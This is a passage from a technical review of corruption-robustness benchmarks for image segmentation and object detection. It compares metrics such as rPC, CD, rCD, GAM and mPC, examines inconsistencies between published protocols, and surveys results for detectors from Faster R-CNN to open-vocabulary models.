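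The Robustness Score uses the same formula as rPC but a different test. Hamscher and colleagues use reduced contrast, uniform noise, two kinds of filtering and scrambled spatial frequencies. For some of these corruptions, the strengths tested include one that leaves the image unchanged, such as 100% contrast. A network that failed completely on every corrupted image would therefore still get a Robustness Score of roughly 7%, whereas its rPC on a standard benchmark would be zero.

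### Corruption degradation

Kamann and Rother score segmentation models by comparing them with a reference model. They adapted the idea from Hendrycks and Dietterich, who divide a classifier's error on each ImageNet-C corruption by AlexNet's error on the same corruption. AlexNet is an early deep network. Dividing by its error adjusts for differences in difficulty between corruptions. Fog, for example, usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so a 40% error rate is a better result in fog.

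For segmentation, Kamann and Rother replace the error with the degradation $D = 1 - mIoU$. The corruption degradation (CD) of a model $f$ on corruption $c$ is its total degradation over the five severity levels, divided by that of the reference model:

$$CD_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} D_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} D_{s,c}^{ref}}$$

A value below 100% means that the model makes fewer errors than the reference, so lower is better. CD does not separate the damage done by the corruption from the errors that the model already makes on clean images. The relative corruption degradation (rCD) subtracts those errors first:

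$$rCD_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(D_{s,c}^f - D_{clean}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(D_{s,c}^{ref} - D_{clean}^{ref}\right)}$$

The formula as printed in the paper is missing brackets, so it appears to subtract the clean degradation only once from the sum of all five levels. A published result shows that it should be subtracted at every level. For GSCNN, a segmentation network with a separate branch for object shapes, the paper reports an rCD of 34% in fog, with the small, fast network ICNet as the reference. GSCNN's mIoU falls from 80.9 to 67.9 in fog, and ICNet's from 65.9 to 27.3. Subtracting the clean degradation at every level gives 13.0 / 38.6, or 34%, while subtracting it once gives 43%.

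As this calculation shows, mIoU values averaged over the severity levels are enough to work out both scores, because the number of levels cancels. Kamann and Rother use MobileNet-V2, a lightweight backbone, as the reference for their DeepLabv3+ models. Its mIoU falls from 72.0 on clean Cityscapes images to 47.4 in fog. With Xception-71, the largest backbone they tested, the mIoU falls from 78.6 to 64.1. The scores for Xception-71 are therefore

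$$CD = \frac{100 - 64.1}{100 - 47.4} = \frac{35.9}{52.6} \approx 68\%$$

$$rCD = \frac{78.6 - 64.1}{72.0 - 47.4} = \frac{14.5}{24.6} \approx 59\%$$

Xception-71 makes about two thirds as many errors as MobileNet-V2 in fog and loses 59% as many points. It is better by both measures.

Under Gaussian noise, GSCNN's mIoU drops from 80.9 to 5.5, while MobileNet-V2's drops from 72.0 to 6.4. CD is 94.5 / 93.6, or about 101%, so the two models perform almost equally badly. But rCD is 75.4 / 65.6, or about 115%, which suggests that GSCNN is clearly less robust.

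Most of that difference comes from the clean scores. If noise had reduced both models to an mIoU of zero, rCD would have been the ratio of their clean scores, 80.9 / 72.0, or 112%. When a corruption brings both scores close to zero, rCD therefore penalises the model with the higher clean score. The two models are much closer on rPC, with GSCNN keeping 7% of its clean score and MobileNet-V2 keeping 9%.

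rPC compares a model's corrupted score with its own clean score, while rCD compares the points the model loses with the points another model loses. A high rPC is therefore good, and a high rCD is bad. If two models lose the same number of points, rCD is 100%, but the one with the higher clean score has the higher rPC.

CD and rCD can also rank models differently, as Hendrycks and Dietterich found for classification. ResNet-50's error on the 15 corruptions averages 76.7% of AlexNet's, but 105.0% by the relative measure. ResNet-50 is right more often on corrupted images, but it loses slightly more accuracy than AlexNet because it is much more accurate on clean images. The first measure matters more to somebody choosing a model for use in bad conditions. The second helps researchers see whether newer networks have become more resistant to corruption or just more accurate overall.

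### How the reference model affects the score

A CD or rCD value means little without the name of the reference model. The table gives the scores for Xception-71 and GSCNN, calculated from the mIoU values in Kamann and Rother.

| Model and corruption | Reference | CD | rCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception-71, fog | MobileNet-V2 | 68% | 59% |
| GSCNN, fog | MobileNet-V2 | 61% | 53% |
| GSCNN, fog | ICNet | 44% | 34% |
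| GSCNN, Gaussian noise | MobileNet-V2 | 101% | 115% |
| GSCNN, Gaussian noise | ICNet | 103% | 131% |

GSCNN looks far more robust in fog when the reference model is ICNet than when it is MobileNet-V2, because ICNet handles fog badly. For a single corruption, changing the reference rescales every model's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. But the ranking can change when scores are averaged over several corruptions, because the reference also determines how much weight each corruption gets.

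With MobileNet-V2 as the reference, one point of mIoU lost to geometric distortion changes the mean CD 2.7 times as much as one point lost to Gaussian noise, because MobileNet-V2 performs well under geometric distortion and badly under Gaussian noise. With ICNet as the reference, the factor is only 1.4. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline can be used, even one that is always wrong. With such a baseline, every corruption has equal weight and the mean CD is 100% minus the mean mIoU.

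The imbalance is worse for rCD, where the divisor can be close to zero. The mild lens blur that Kamann and Rother call PSF blur lowers MobileNet-V2's score by only 1.5 points and Xception-71's by only 2.2, but the resulting rCD for Xception-71 is 147%. If Xception-71 had scored half a point higher on the blurred images, its rCD would have been 113%. Kamann and Rother therefore leave PSF blur out when they average the scores over corruptions.

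### Scoring by the worst corruption

A model with a good average can still fail completely on one type of damage. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a study of 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, therefore introduces the generalization ability measure (GAM), which is the lowest score over all corruptions at one severity level:

$$GAM_s = \min_{c} P_{c,s}$$

The study uses level 3. P is mIoU for segmentation and AP for detection, so higher is better. GAM takes the worst case over corruptions, but unlike an adversarial test, it does not search for the most harmful change to each image.

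Scoring by the minimum instead of the mean can change which model ranks higher. Averaged over the 19 corruptions that Kamann and Rother tested, GSCNN has an mIoU of 41.7 and MobileNet-V2 has 35.4. But GSCNN's worst result is 2.6, under impulse noise, while MobileNet-V2's is 6.4, under Gaussian noise. These figures are averages over severity levels, so the minimum is not strictly a GAM. Neither model is usable at its worst, so the 3.8-point difference is a weak reason to prefer MobileNet-V2.

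The detection results in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* have the same problem on a larger scale. For detectors, the study adds corruptions that account for scene depth. Most corruptions leave the detectors with reasonable scores, but a few of the depth-based ones, including two kinds of motion blur and a fog, make them fail almost completely. As a result, GAM is close to zero for all the detectors and hardly distinguishes between them. The study justifies keeping these corruptions on the grounds that they are very realistic and expose a real weakness. That is a fair argument for reporting the failures, but GAM is still not much use for ranking the detectors.

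GAM also depends heavily on the list of corruptions. Adding one can lower a model's GAM but never raise it, so values from a longer list tend to be lower. A flaw in a single corruption can affect GAM more than mPC. For example, the misplaced boxes under elastic transform affect only one of the 15 corruptions averaged in mPC, but GAM depends entirely on that corruption if it gives the lowest score.

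*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that its main findings stay the same when it uses averages instead. The choice may therefore matter little for broad trends across dozens of models, though it can reverse the order of two individual models. The mean is better for general ranking, but the lowest score is worth reporting too, along with the corruption that caused it.

### Weights that ignore how often damage occurs

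mPC gives each corruption and each severity level the same weight. This is simple and prevents researchers from choosing weights that suit their own model, but it does not reflect any particular camera's conditions. A user who knew the likely conditions could replace the equal weights with estimated frequencies:

$$P_{expected} = \sum_{c,s} w_{c,s}\, P_{c,s}, \qquad \sum_{c,s} w_{c,s} = 1$$

The weight given to each corruption can change which model ranks first. Over all 19 corruptions in the Heidelberg study, Xception-71 has a mean mIoU of 46.8 and GSCNN has 41.7. For a camera that faced only fog and brightness changes, weighted equally, GSCNN would score 71.9 and Xception-71 would score 66.1. GSCNN's low average is largely due to noise, which might hardly affect a good camera in daylight.

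mPC also leaves out clean images, which may be most of what a detector sees. Adding ordinary COCO images to the stylised ones gives the best mPC on COCO-C, but the resulting detector is 1.7 points worse on clean images than the standard one. If a share $q$ of all images is corrupted in the same mix as the benchmark, the expected score is roughly

$$(1 - q)\,P + q\,mPC$$

This is only an approximation, because the AP of a mixed test set is not exactly the average of the separate APs. Setting the expected scores of the two detectors equal gives

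$$36.3 - 18.1q = 34.6 - 14.2q$$

so $q$ is about 0.44. By this estimate, the extra training pays off on COCO only if more than about 44% of the images are corrupted. On PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes, where the clean score drops by just 0.1 points, it pays off once corrupted images make up a few percent of the total at most. mPC alone would recommend the same training in all three cases.

Weighting the severity levels equally may not reflect how often each occurs, since slight blur is presumably more common than extreme blur. For noise, Kamann and Rother average only the first three of the five levels because the effect is so strong, which makes their noise scores higher than five-level averages would be.

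### Families of unequal size

The 15 standard corruptions consist of three kinds of noise and four each of blur, weather and digital damage. Noise therefore has a weight of 20% in mPC, and each of the other families has about 27%. Averaging within each family first would give all four a weight of 25%.

Averaging over corruption families instead of individual corruptions makes little difference for the standard list. If a detector scored 12 on every noise corruption and 20 on everything else, its mPC would be 18.4 and its average over families would be 18.0. The effect is larger for the 19 corruptions of Kamann and Rother, which include five kinds of noise and five of blur but only one geometric distortion. GSCNN leads MobileNet-V2 by 6.3 points in the plain average. If each of the five groups counts equally, the lead shrinks to 2.2 points, mainly because GSCNN performs poorly under geometric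 distortion, which then makes up a fifth of the score.

Neither way of averaging is obviously right. Gaussian, shot and impulse noise all add fine grain to the image, so a model that is weak against one is often weak against the others, and a plain average counts much the same weakness three times. But the families are only loose groupings. ImageNet-C puts both brightness and snow under "weather", although they have little in common. Publishing the score for each corruption lets readers apply their own weights.

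### AP50 and AP are different scales

Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 has an rPC of 60.4% on Pascal-C, 50.2% on COCO-C and 33.4% on Cityscapes-C. The Pascal-C figure is based on AP50 and the other two on AP, following the custom for each dataset, so it is not comparable with them even though rPC divides by the clean score. Michaelis and colleagues attribute the difference between Pascal-C and Cityscapes-C to the images, which are fairly simple in PASCAL VOC and contain many small objects in Cityscapes.

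If a detector finds every object in a set of clean images, with no false detections, and draws each box with an IoU of 0.87, its AP50 is 100 and its AP is 80, because the boxes pass eight of the ten thresholds. If blur then lowers the IoU of every box to 0.67 but causes no missed or false detections, AP50 stays at 100, while AP falls to 40 because the boxes pass four thresholds. The rPC is therefore 100% by AP50 and 50% by AP.

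Real corruptions also make detectors miss objects, which lowers both scores, so the true effect is probably much smaller. Michaelis and colleagues report only AP50 for Pascal-C and only AP for COCO-C, so their results can't show how much of the ten-point gap in rPC is due to the stricter score. COCO-C and Cityscapes-C (detection) use the same measure, but they differ in images, object classes and the effective strength of their corruptions.

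## Why published scores often cannot be compared

Two papers can use the same dataset and metric but run different tests. The rules Michaelis and colleagues set in 2019 require researchers to tune on the four validation corruptions, never train on the 15 test corruptions, test at all five severity levels, and report clean P, mPC and rPC.

The rules do not fix the training data or the input image size, and size alone can change a score more than most robustness methods do. *VLOD-TTA* (Belal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) tested YOLO-World on clean Cityscapes images. YOLO-World is an open-vocabulary detector, meaning it finds objects named in free text instead of a fixed list of classes. Its AP was 18.8 with images shrunk to 640 by 640 pixels and 28.5 at 1024 by 1024. At the smaller size, merging the class "rider" into "person" raised AP to 21.3.

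### Shorter lists and fewer severity levels

Other studies use different corruptions and severity levels. Kamann and Rother average scores for noise over only the first three levels, *SegFormer* uses 16 corruptions, and *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tests only at level 3.

Belal and colleagues list YOLO-World's AP on COCO-C for every corruption at every severity level. Averaging these scores in different ways shows how much each shortcut would change this detector's average.

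| Scores included in the average | AP |
|---|---|
| 15 corruptions, levels 1–5 (mPC) | 19.1 |
| The same, but noise at levels 1–3 only | 20.5 |
| 15 corruptions, level 3 only | 18.7 |
| 15 corruptions, level 5 only | 9.9 |
| The four highest-scoring corruptions, level 3 | 30.3 |
| The four lowest-scoring corruptions, level 3 | 8.5 |

Leaving out the two strongest noise levels adds about 1.5 points. Belal and colleagues' own method for making the detector more robust adds 1.8.

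Level 3 alone comes close to the full mPC here and needs only a fifth of the corrupted images. This makes it a reasonable choice for a study of many models, but for a single corruption the level 3 score can be well above or below the five-level average. On reduced contrast, YOLO-World scores 29.7 at level 3 but only 5.4 at level 5, which lowers its average to 24.4. On glass blur, it scores 6.3 at level 3 and averages 12.7.

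The choice of corruptions matters most when the list is short. *CORE-MTL* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports an mIoU of 61.0 on "Cityscapes-C" for a network trained to segment street scenes and estimate depth at the same time. That score is an average over four corruptions and is 84% of the network's clean score of 72.3. GSCNN keeps only about 52% of its clean score over Kamann and Rother's 19 corruptions. The four corruptions may be easier on average than the 19, so these percentages are not enough to conclude that the newer network is more robust.

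### How corruptions are assigned to images

The original benchmark applies every corruption at every level to every image. Becker and colleagues contrast this with the method of Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), who also built a test set called COCO-C but gave each image only one corruption at one level, in rotation. Their test set is the same size as the uncorrupted one, so a detector can process it 75 times faster than a set with every combination.

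Rotating corruptions through a test set, so that each image gets only one, leaves few images for each condition. If 5,000 images rotate through 15 corruptions at five levels, each combination gets about 67 images. At 7.7 objects per image and 80 classes, that is roughly six objects per class, too few for a reliable AP. Researchers can instead calculate one AP for the whole mixed set, but this is not an mPC. AP also tends to be lower on larger test sets, so Michaelis and colleagues used 725 photographs of each kind when they compared clear, rainy and snowy conditions.

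Other researchers apply several corruptions in a chain, which is closer to real camera images, where darkness, motion and compression can occur together. The order can greatly change the result. Gaussian noise at level 5 has a standard deviation of 0.38. Defocus blur at level 5 averages each pixel over a disk of about 314 pixels, so applying it after the noise reduces the standard deviation to roughly 0.38 / √314, or 0.02. If the blur comes first, the noise keeps its full strength. Becker and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the order. They also describe random chains, which are better suited to training and stress tests than to a fixed benchmark.

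Benchmarks named "COCO-C" can differ in method and even in the type of damage. Becker and colleagues list a COCO-C by Liu and colleagues (2024) that imitates camera faults such as a damaged sensor, and another variant that adds local distortions to global ones. Corruption names can also be ambiguous. Gaussian blur at level 1 clearly changes a COCO image in the ImageNet-C code but leaves it practically unchanged in a set of distortions designed for research on image quality.

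### Detectors that adapt during the test

Test-time adaptation updates a model on the unlabelled test images during the test. A common approach is to lower the entropy of the class probabilities for each candidate box. Entropy is high when the probability is spread across several classes and zero when one class has all of it. Lowering it makes the detector's predictions more confident, possibly including the wrong ones.

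Belal and colleagues reduce this danger by giving more weight to boxes that agree with their neighbours:

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,H(p_i)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = |C(i)|^{1.1}$$

$H(p_i)$ is the entropy for box $i$, and $|C(i)|$ is the number of boxes in its group of overlapping boxes with the same predicted class. In one example, 167 boxes surround a real person with a top score of 0.14, while 45 boxes mark a dog that isn't there, with a top score of 0.15. Ordinary entropy minimisation makes the detector report the dog. The formula gives each person box about 4.2 times the weight of a dog box, and the detector then finds only the person. The method also selects the text descriptions of each class that best fit the image. It makes one update per image, then resets the detector.

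*Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of a detector, a "teacher" and a "student". The teacher labels the test images, and the student learns from those labels on strongly altered versions of the images. The method then moves the teacher's parameters slightly towards the student's. It also stores confident detections from earlier images and uses them to correct later detections, so its score can depend on which images it has already processed.

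Both groups tested Grounding DINO, another open-vocabulary detector, on COCO-C. Its average AP was 20.6 without adaptation, 26.0 with Gao and colleagues' method and 26.2 with Belal and colleagues'. Belal and colleagues measured 211 milliseconds per image without adaptation, 702 with Gao and colleagues' method and 532 with their own. They ran Gao and colleagues' method on four images at a time, as its designers had, and found that it performed worse on one at a time, which may be a problem for a car that has to react to each frame as it arrives.

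An unadapted score measures how well a detector's training prepared it for unfamiliar corruptions, while an adapted score also reflects what the detector can learn from the corrupted images, given enough time and computing power. An adapted detector has trained on the test corruptions, though without labels, so its score does not belong in the same ranking as the 2019 baselines. The fair comparison is with the same detector before adaptation. Adaptation can also lower accuracy. Gao and colleagues report that Tent, a standard method that minimizes entropy, cut Faster R-CNN's average AP50 on Pascal-C from 30.5 to 8.3.

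The severity level is often unclear in these papers. Belal and colleagues report results for each of the five levels of COCO-C with YOLO-World, but their tables for Grounding DINO don't give a level. Their table on fine-tuning before adaptation doesn't give one either, although its scores for the detector without fine-tuning match their level 4 results on all 15 corruptions. Gao and colleagues' description of their datasets lists the 15 corruptions but no level.

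Even a familiar baseline's score is hard to interpret when the paper does not state the severity level. Gao and colleagues report 30.5 on Pascal-C for an unadapted Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, while Michaelis and colleagues report 48.6 for a detector of the same description. Testing only at a high severity level could explain a gap of this size. YOLO-World's average on COCO-C falls by a similar proportion, from 19.1 over all levels to 13.4 at level 4. But the two Faster R-CNN detectors may also differ in their training, so the scores alone are not enough to conclude that severity is the cause.

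### The Cityscapes-C baseline: 12.2 or 15.4?

Detection scores on Cityscapes-C have a similar discrepancy. Michaelis and colleagues report an mPC of 12.2 for Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. Two later papers on training detectors for unfamiliar conditions, *Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection* and *PhysAug*, list a baseline of 15.4, which is 26% higher before either paper's improvements.

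Because mPC equals P times rPC, a change in either could explain the gap. If the later baseline had the same rPC as in 2019, 33.4%, its clean AP would have to be about 46 instead of 36.4. If it had the same clean AP, its rPC would have to be about 42%. The first step is therefore to compare the clean scores.

Differences in training could affect both numbers. Michaelis and colleagues trained on one GPU for 64 epochs (passes through the training images) and cut the learning rate to a tenth after 48. They varied the shorter side of the training images between 800 and 1,024 pixels. A different schedule, image size or set of starting weights could produce a better detector, and a different version of the corruption code could make the test easier. We cannot tell from the two mPC values which of these happened. Two papers report 15.4, but this is weak confirmation because authors often copy baselines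 from earlier work.

The choice of baseline changes how large an improvement looks. Michaelis and colleagues reached an mPC of 17.2 by adding stylised images to the training set, a gain of 5.0 points over their own baseline. Against the later baseline, the gain would be only 1.8 points. To measure what a method contributes, researchers need to train the baseline and the improved detector with the same code and settings.

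### Training on something similar to the test

The ban on training with the test corruptions does not cover close imitations, such as random noise generated with a slightly different formula. If training on such noise raised the scores for the three noise corruptions by 10 points each and changed nothing else, mPC would rise by 2.0 points. Michaelis and colleagues gained only slightly more on COCO-C, 2.2 points, by adding stylised images to the training data, which helped across all the corruptions.

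In *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured how similar training augmentations for image classification were to the test corruptions and found that greater similarity went with better scores. They also built a second test from ten corruptions that look unlike those in ImageNet-C. Several recent augmentation methods did much worse on it, so part of their success on ImageNet-C had come from their similarity to its corruptions.

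In detection, too, the image changes used in training can overlap with the test corruptions. Gao and colleagues note that some of the methods they compare on COCO-C start from weights trained with random changes in brightness and contrast, and that this helps them adapt to corrupted images. Brightness and contrast are two of the 15 test corruptions. Gao and colleagues' own method also changes brightness and contrast, among other things, in the student's images during adaptation.

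Their results cannot show how much the overlap matters. One of the methods with those starting weights scores 28.7 on the contrast corruption, against 22.9 for the unadapted Faster R-CNN, but 37.8 on brightness, against 38.4. The table does not mark the unadapted detector as having the same starting weights, so the comparison may mix the effects of training and adaptation. A cleaner experiment would be to train one detector with the brightness and contrast changes and one without, then test both on corruptions unlike either change.

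Banning every augmentation that resembles a test corruption would be impractical, and training on noise makes sense for a detector that only needs to work in noise. But the resulting score is evidence of robustness to noise, and a paper should not present it as general robustness. Separate results for each corruption make such cases easier to spot, because an improvement confined to one family of corruptions suggests that the training targeted it.

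### What a paper needs to report

Becker and colleagues recommend that researchers name the corruption code, its severity settings and the way they assigned corruptions to images. For a detection or segmentation score that others can reuse, a paper should give at least the following:

- the task, the source images, the classes scored and the metric, including whether "mAP" means AP or AP50
- every corruption and severity level in the average, with the version of the code and any random seed
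- the rule for assigning corruptions to images and, for chains, their order
- the size of the images when the corruption is applied and when they enter the network
- the training data, starting weights and training schedule, and every augmentation, including those that resemble a test corruption
- the clean score of the same trained model, and which baselines the authors ran themselves
- for test-time adaptation, the score before adaptation, the number of images processed together, their order, and when the model resets

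The most useful addition to a paper's results is the full table of 76 scores, which fits on a page. Readers can use it to calculate a level 3 average, a noise score over three levels, or mPC. If a paper publishes only its own average, anyone using a different protocol has to rerun the whole test.

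## How far object detectors fall

In the first tests on the three benchmarks, in 2019, Michaelis and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone kept 60.4% of its clean score on Pascal-C, 50.2% on COCO-C and 33.4% on Cityscapes-C. Much stronger detectors exist today, but the 2019 results are still useful for comparing designs because the group ran twelve detectors on COCO-C with the same corruption code, so differences in protocol cannot explain why one did better than another.

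| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | rPC | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 50.1% | 17.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% | 18.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 54.2% | 17.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101-32x4d | 40.1 | 22.3 | 55.5% | 17.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101-64x4d | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% | 17.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50, deformable | 40.0 | 22.4 | 56.1% | 17.6 |
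| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101-64x4d, deformable | 43.4 | 26.7 | 61.6% | 16.7 |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 50.1% | 18.6 |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50, deformable | 41.1 | 23.3 | 56.7% | 17.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 49.7% | 20.3 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 50.2% | 20.5 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101-64x4d | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% | 17.9 |

ResNet-101 is a deeper version of ResNet-50, and ResNeXt-101 splits its convolutions into 32 or 64 parallel groups. RetinaNet skips region proposals and predicts boxes in one pass. Cascade R-CNN sends each box through several heads in sequence, each refining the previous head's result. Hybrid Task Cascade refines boxes and masks together in this way.

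Clean scores range from 35.6 to 50.6, yet every detector loses between 16.7 and 20.5 points on corrupted images. Hybrid Task Cascade has the best rPC of the twelve. It loses as many points as RetinaNet, the weakest on clean images, but its rPC is higher because its clean score is 15 points higher.

### Backbone versus head

Replacing Faster R-CNN's ResNet-50 backbone with ResNeXt-101-64x4d adds 5.0 points of AP on clean images and 5.2 on corrupted ones. Replacing its head with the Cascade head adds 4.1 points on clean images but only 1.9, less than half as much, on corrupted ones.

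Three detectors score nearly the same on clean images but differ on corrupted ones. On clean images, Faster R-CNN scores 40.1 with a ResNeXt-101-32x4d backbone and 40.0 with a deformable ResNet-50, and Cascade R-CNN scores 40.4 with an ordinary ResNet-50. On corrupted images, the two detectors with improved backbones score 22.3 and 22.4, and Cascade R-CNN scores 20.1. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so a two-point gap would be weak evidence on its own, but the other rows of the table follow the same pattern.

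Deformable convolutions modify the backbone by learning to shift the positions each convolution samples to suit the image, instead of using a fixed grid of neighbouring positions. Using them in the later stages of ResNet-50 adds 3.7 points to Faster R-CNN's clean score and 4.2 to its mPC. With the larger ResNeXt-101-64x4d, they add 2.1 and 3.3 points. With both backbones, the detector loses slightly fewer points under corruption than it does with ordinary convolutions.

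Michaelis and colleagues explain the pattern by the order in which a detector works. The head only receives the features that the backbone has computed, so if noise has already removed a pedestrian from those features, the head cannot recover the pedestrian. For every corruption except those in the blur family, they found that Faster R-CNN loses roughly the same number of points whichever backbone it uses.

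A point of clean AP gained through the backbone therefore helps more in bad conditions than one gained through the head. Hybrid Task Cascade beats Faster R-CNN with ResNeXt-101-64x4d by 9.3 points on both clean and corrupted images, but it combines a strong backbone with a better head and additional training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much each part contributes.

### Instance segmentation

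Detectors that also draw masks lose almost the same share of their mask score as of their box score.

| Benchmark | Detector and backbone | Clean mask AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-C | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 34.2 | 16.8 | 49.1% |
| COCO-C | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50, deformable | 37.2 | 20.7 | 55.7% |
| COCO-C | Cascade Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 35.7 | 17.6 | 49.3% |
| COCO-C | Hybrid Task Cascade, ResNeXt-101-64x4d | 43.8 | 28.1 | 64.0% |
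| Cityscapes-C (instance segmentation) | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 32.7 | 10.0 | 30.5% |

The rPC for masks is at most about one percentage point below the rPC for boxes. This is unsurprising for Mask R-CNN, which draws a mask only inside a box it has already found, so missing an object lowers both scores. The Cascade head again helps less under corruption, adding 1.5 points to the clean mask score and 0.8 to the corrupted one.

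On Cityscapes-C, Mask R-CNN has a higher clean box score than Faster R-CNN (37.5 against 36.4) but a lower mPC (11.7 against 12.2), so choosing between them by clean score would give slightly worse performance on corrupted images.

### The 61 detectors of DetecBench

DetecBench, the detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, tests 61 detectors, from Faster R-CNN to models released in 2024, on COCO at corruption severity level 3. It finds a strong positive correlation between a detector's score on clean images and its robustness to corruptions. However, scores on corrupted images are still much lower than scores on clean ones, and clean scores have risen faster over the years than robustness has.

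The newer detectors also show that the backbone and the head affect robustness differently. Many of them descend from DETR, which replaces preset candidate boxes with a set of learned "object queries", each of which can predict one object in the image. Detectors of this type have the highest clean scores in DetecBench, but most are no more robust than older designs. With a ResNet-50 backbone, DDQ-DETR, DINO and Co-DETR have decent clean scores but very poor robustness. Only the few detectors of this type with a large Swin backbone are robust.

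Swin is a transformer, a network that uses a mechanism called attention to let each part of the image use information from other parts. DetecBench finds that transformer backbones clearly beat convolutional ones on corrupted images. The one exception is ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with a modernised design, which comes close to the Swin models, so attention may not be the reason for the advantage. The Swin and ConvNeXt models are also newer than the ResNets, and better training could account for part of the advantage.

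Model size has a moderate effect on robustness. Detectors with more parameters tend to be more robust, and CenterNet with the small ResNet-18 backbone consistently does badly. But the type of backbone and the way a detector proposes boxes appear to matter more than the number of parameters.

These comparisons use GAM, the worst-case score. Three of the eight depth-based, or 3D, corruptions (two motion blurs and a fog) bring GAM close to zero for nearly every detector. The trends also hold for average scores.

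A detector's mean AP over the 3D corruptions correlates very strongly with its mean AP over the 15 standard 2D corruptions, so the 2D set is a good substitute for most purposes. Researchers who only want to rank detectors can skip the 3D corruptions, which take much longer to compute. But even detectors with a good average on the 2D set fail almost completely on three of the 3D corruptions.

### Robustness to adversarial attacks

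DetecBench also attacks the detectors with two standard methods, BIM and PGD. Both change the pixels step by step in whichever direction increases the detector's error. BIM starts from the clean image and PGD from a randomly altered copy. Each attack can take up to 20 steps and change each colour value by at most 8 in total, on a scale of 0 to 255.

The study is inconsistent about whether detectors with higher clean scores resist these attacks better. Its discussion describes a weak positive correlation, while its conclusions report none. For FGSM, a weaker attack that changes the image in a single step, the study reports a high correlation for most detectors. These results suggest that better detectors hold up better against a simple attack, but that this advantage mostly disappears when the attack can adapt to the model over several steps.

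Resistance to attacks and robustness to corruptions show no correlation across the detectors. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the near-zero GAM values would hide a moderate relationship. A more specific hint comes from one detector, TOOD. It is fairly robust to corruptions, about equally so with a Swin or a ConvNeXt backbone, but its resistance to attacks is relatively high with Swin and among the lowest with ConvNeXt.

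### Recent real-time detectors

YOLO detectors find all objects in a single pass and are popular where speed matters. Becker and colleagues tested the medium-sized versions of YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLO11 on corrupted COCO images for their taxonomy of image degradations. They also tested RT-DETR, a fast detector from the DETR family. All four models were trained on clean COCO images and ran on 640-pixel inputs.

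*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, tested the same four detectors on a mixed test set in which each image gets one corruption. AP fell at each step in severity for every detector, including both YOLO and transformer-based designs, and the four curves had similar shapes.

Both papers plot their scores in graphs and heat maps and give no mPC to compare with Faster R-CNN's 18.2. They present the comparison as a check that their findings hold across architectures, and it would be a mistake to use it to rank the four detectors. The comparison does show that newer real-time detectors still lose accuracy steadily as images get worse.

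### Open-vocabulary detectors

Belal and colleagues tested the small version of YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector, on COCO-C and measured an mPC of 19.1, barely above the 18.2 of the older Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. The gap is smaller than one might expect, because open-vocabulary detectors learn from very large collections of images and text, which presumably contain many blurred, dark and badly compressed photographs. The comparison favours Faster R-CNN in one respect, since it had trained on COCO and YOLO-World was used without any COCO-specific training.

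*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) investigated why such detectors differ. It tested six detector families on its own versions of pixelation, motion blur and turbulence (the shimmer of hot air). Its pixelation shrinks the image and enlarges it again with smooth interpolation, which removes detail without leaving the hard-edged blocks of the COCO-C version. The table gives some of the results on COCO.

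| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | Pixelated AP | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World v2, small | Convolutional | 37.5 | 5.3 | 14% |
| YOLO-World v2, extra large | Convolutional | 47.5 | 12.6 | 27% |
| GLIP-T | Swin-T | 46.6 | 26.2 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO-T | Swin-T | 48.5 | 29.3 | 60% |
| GLIP-L | Swin-L | 51.2 | 34.2 | 67% |
| MM-Grounding-DINO-L | Swin-L | 53.0 | 37.6 | 71% |
| GLEE-Lite, first training stage | ResNet-50 | 42.6 | 23.0 | 54% |
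| GLEE-Plus, first training stage | Swin-L | 44.0 | 36.2 | 82% |
| GLEE-Pro, first training stage | EVA-02 | 50.8 | 44.7 | 88% |

GLEE offers the clearest comparison because its three versions share a framework and a training procedure. GLEE-Lite and GLEE-Plus are only 1.4 points apart on clean images, but GLEE-Plus leads by 13.2 points on pixelated ones. The clean scores alone don't reveal how much the larger backbone helps with pixelation.

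The small YOLO-World keeps 14% of its score here. If Belal and colleagues used the same trained model, it would keep about 51% of its clean AP of 37.5 on COCO-C as a whole. A detector's result on one strong corruption is a poor guide to its average over all 15.

Pathak and colleagues find that detectors with similar backbones are similarly robust, with three exceptions among 23. Robustness also rises with the size of the detector. The correlation on COCO is 0.68 for pixelation, 0.78 for turbulence and 0.77 for motion blur, somewhat stronger than the moderate link in DetecBench. The benefit seems to level off, since EVA-02, with 303 million parameters, is about as robust overall as Swin-L, with 195 million. Robustness correlates more weakly with the amount of training data, at 0.35 to 0.42.

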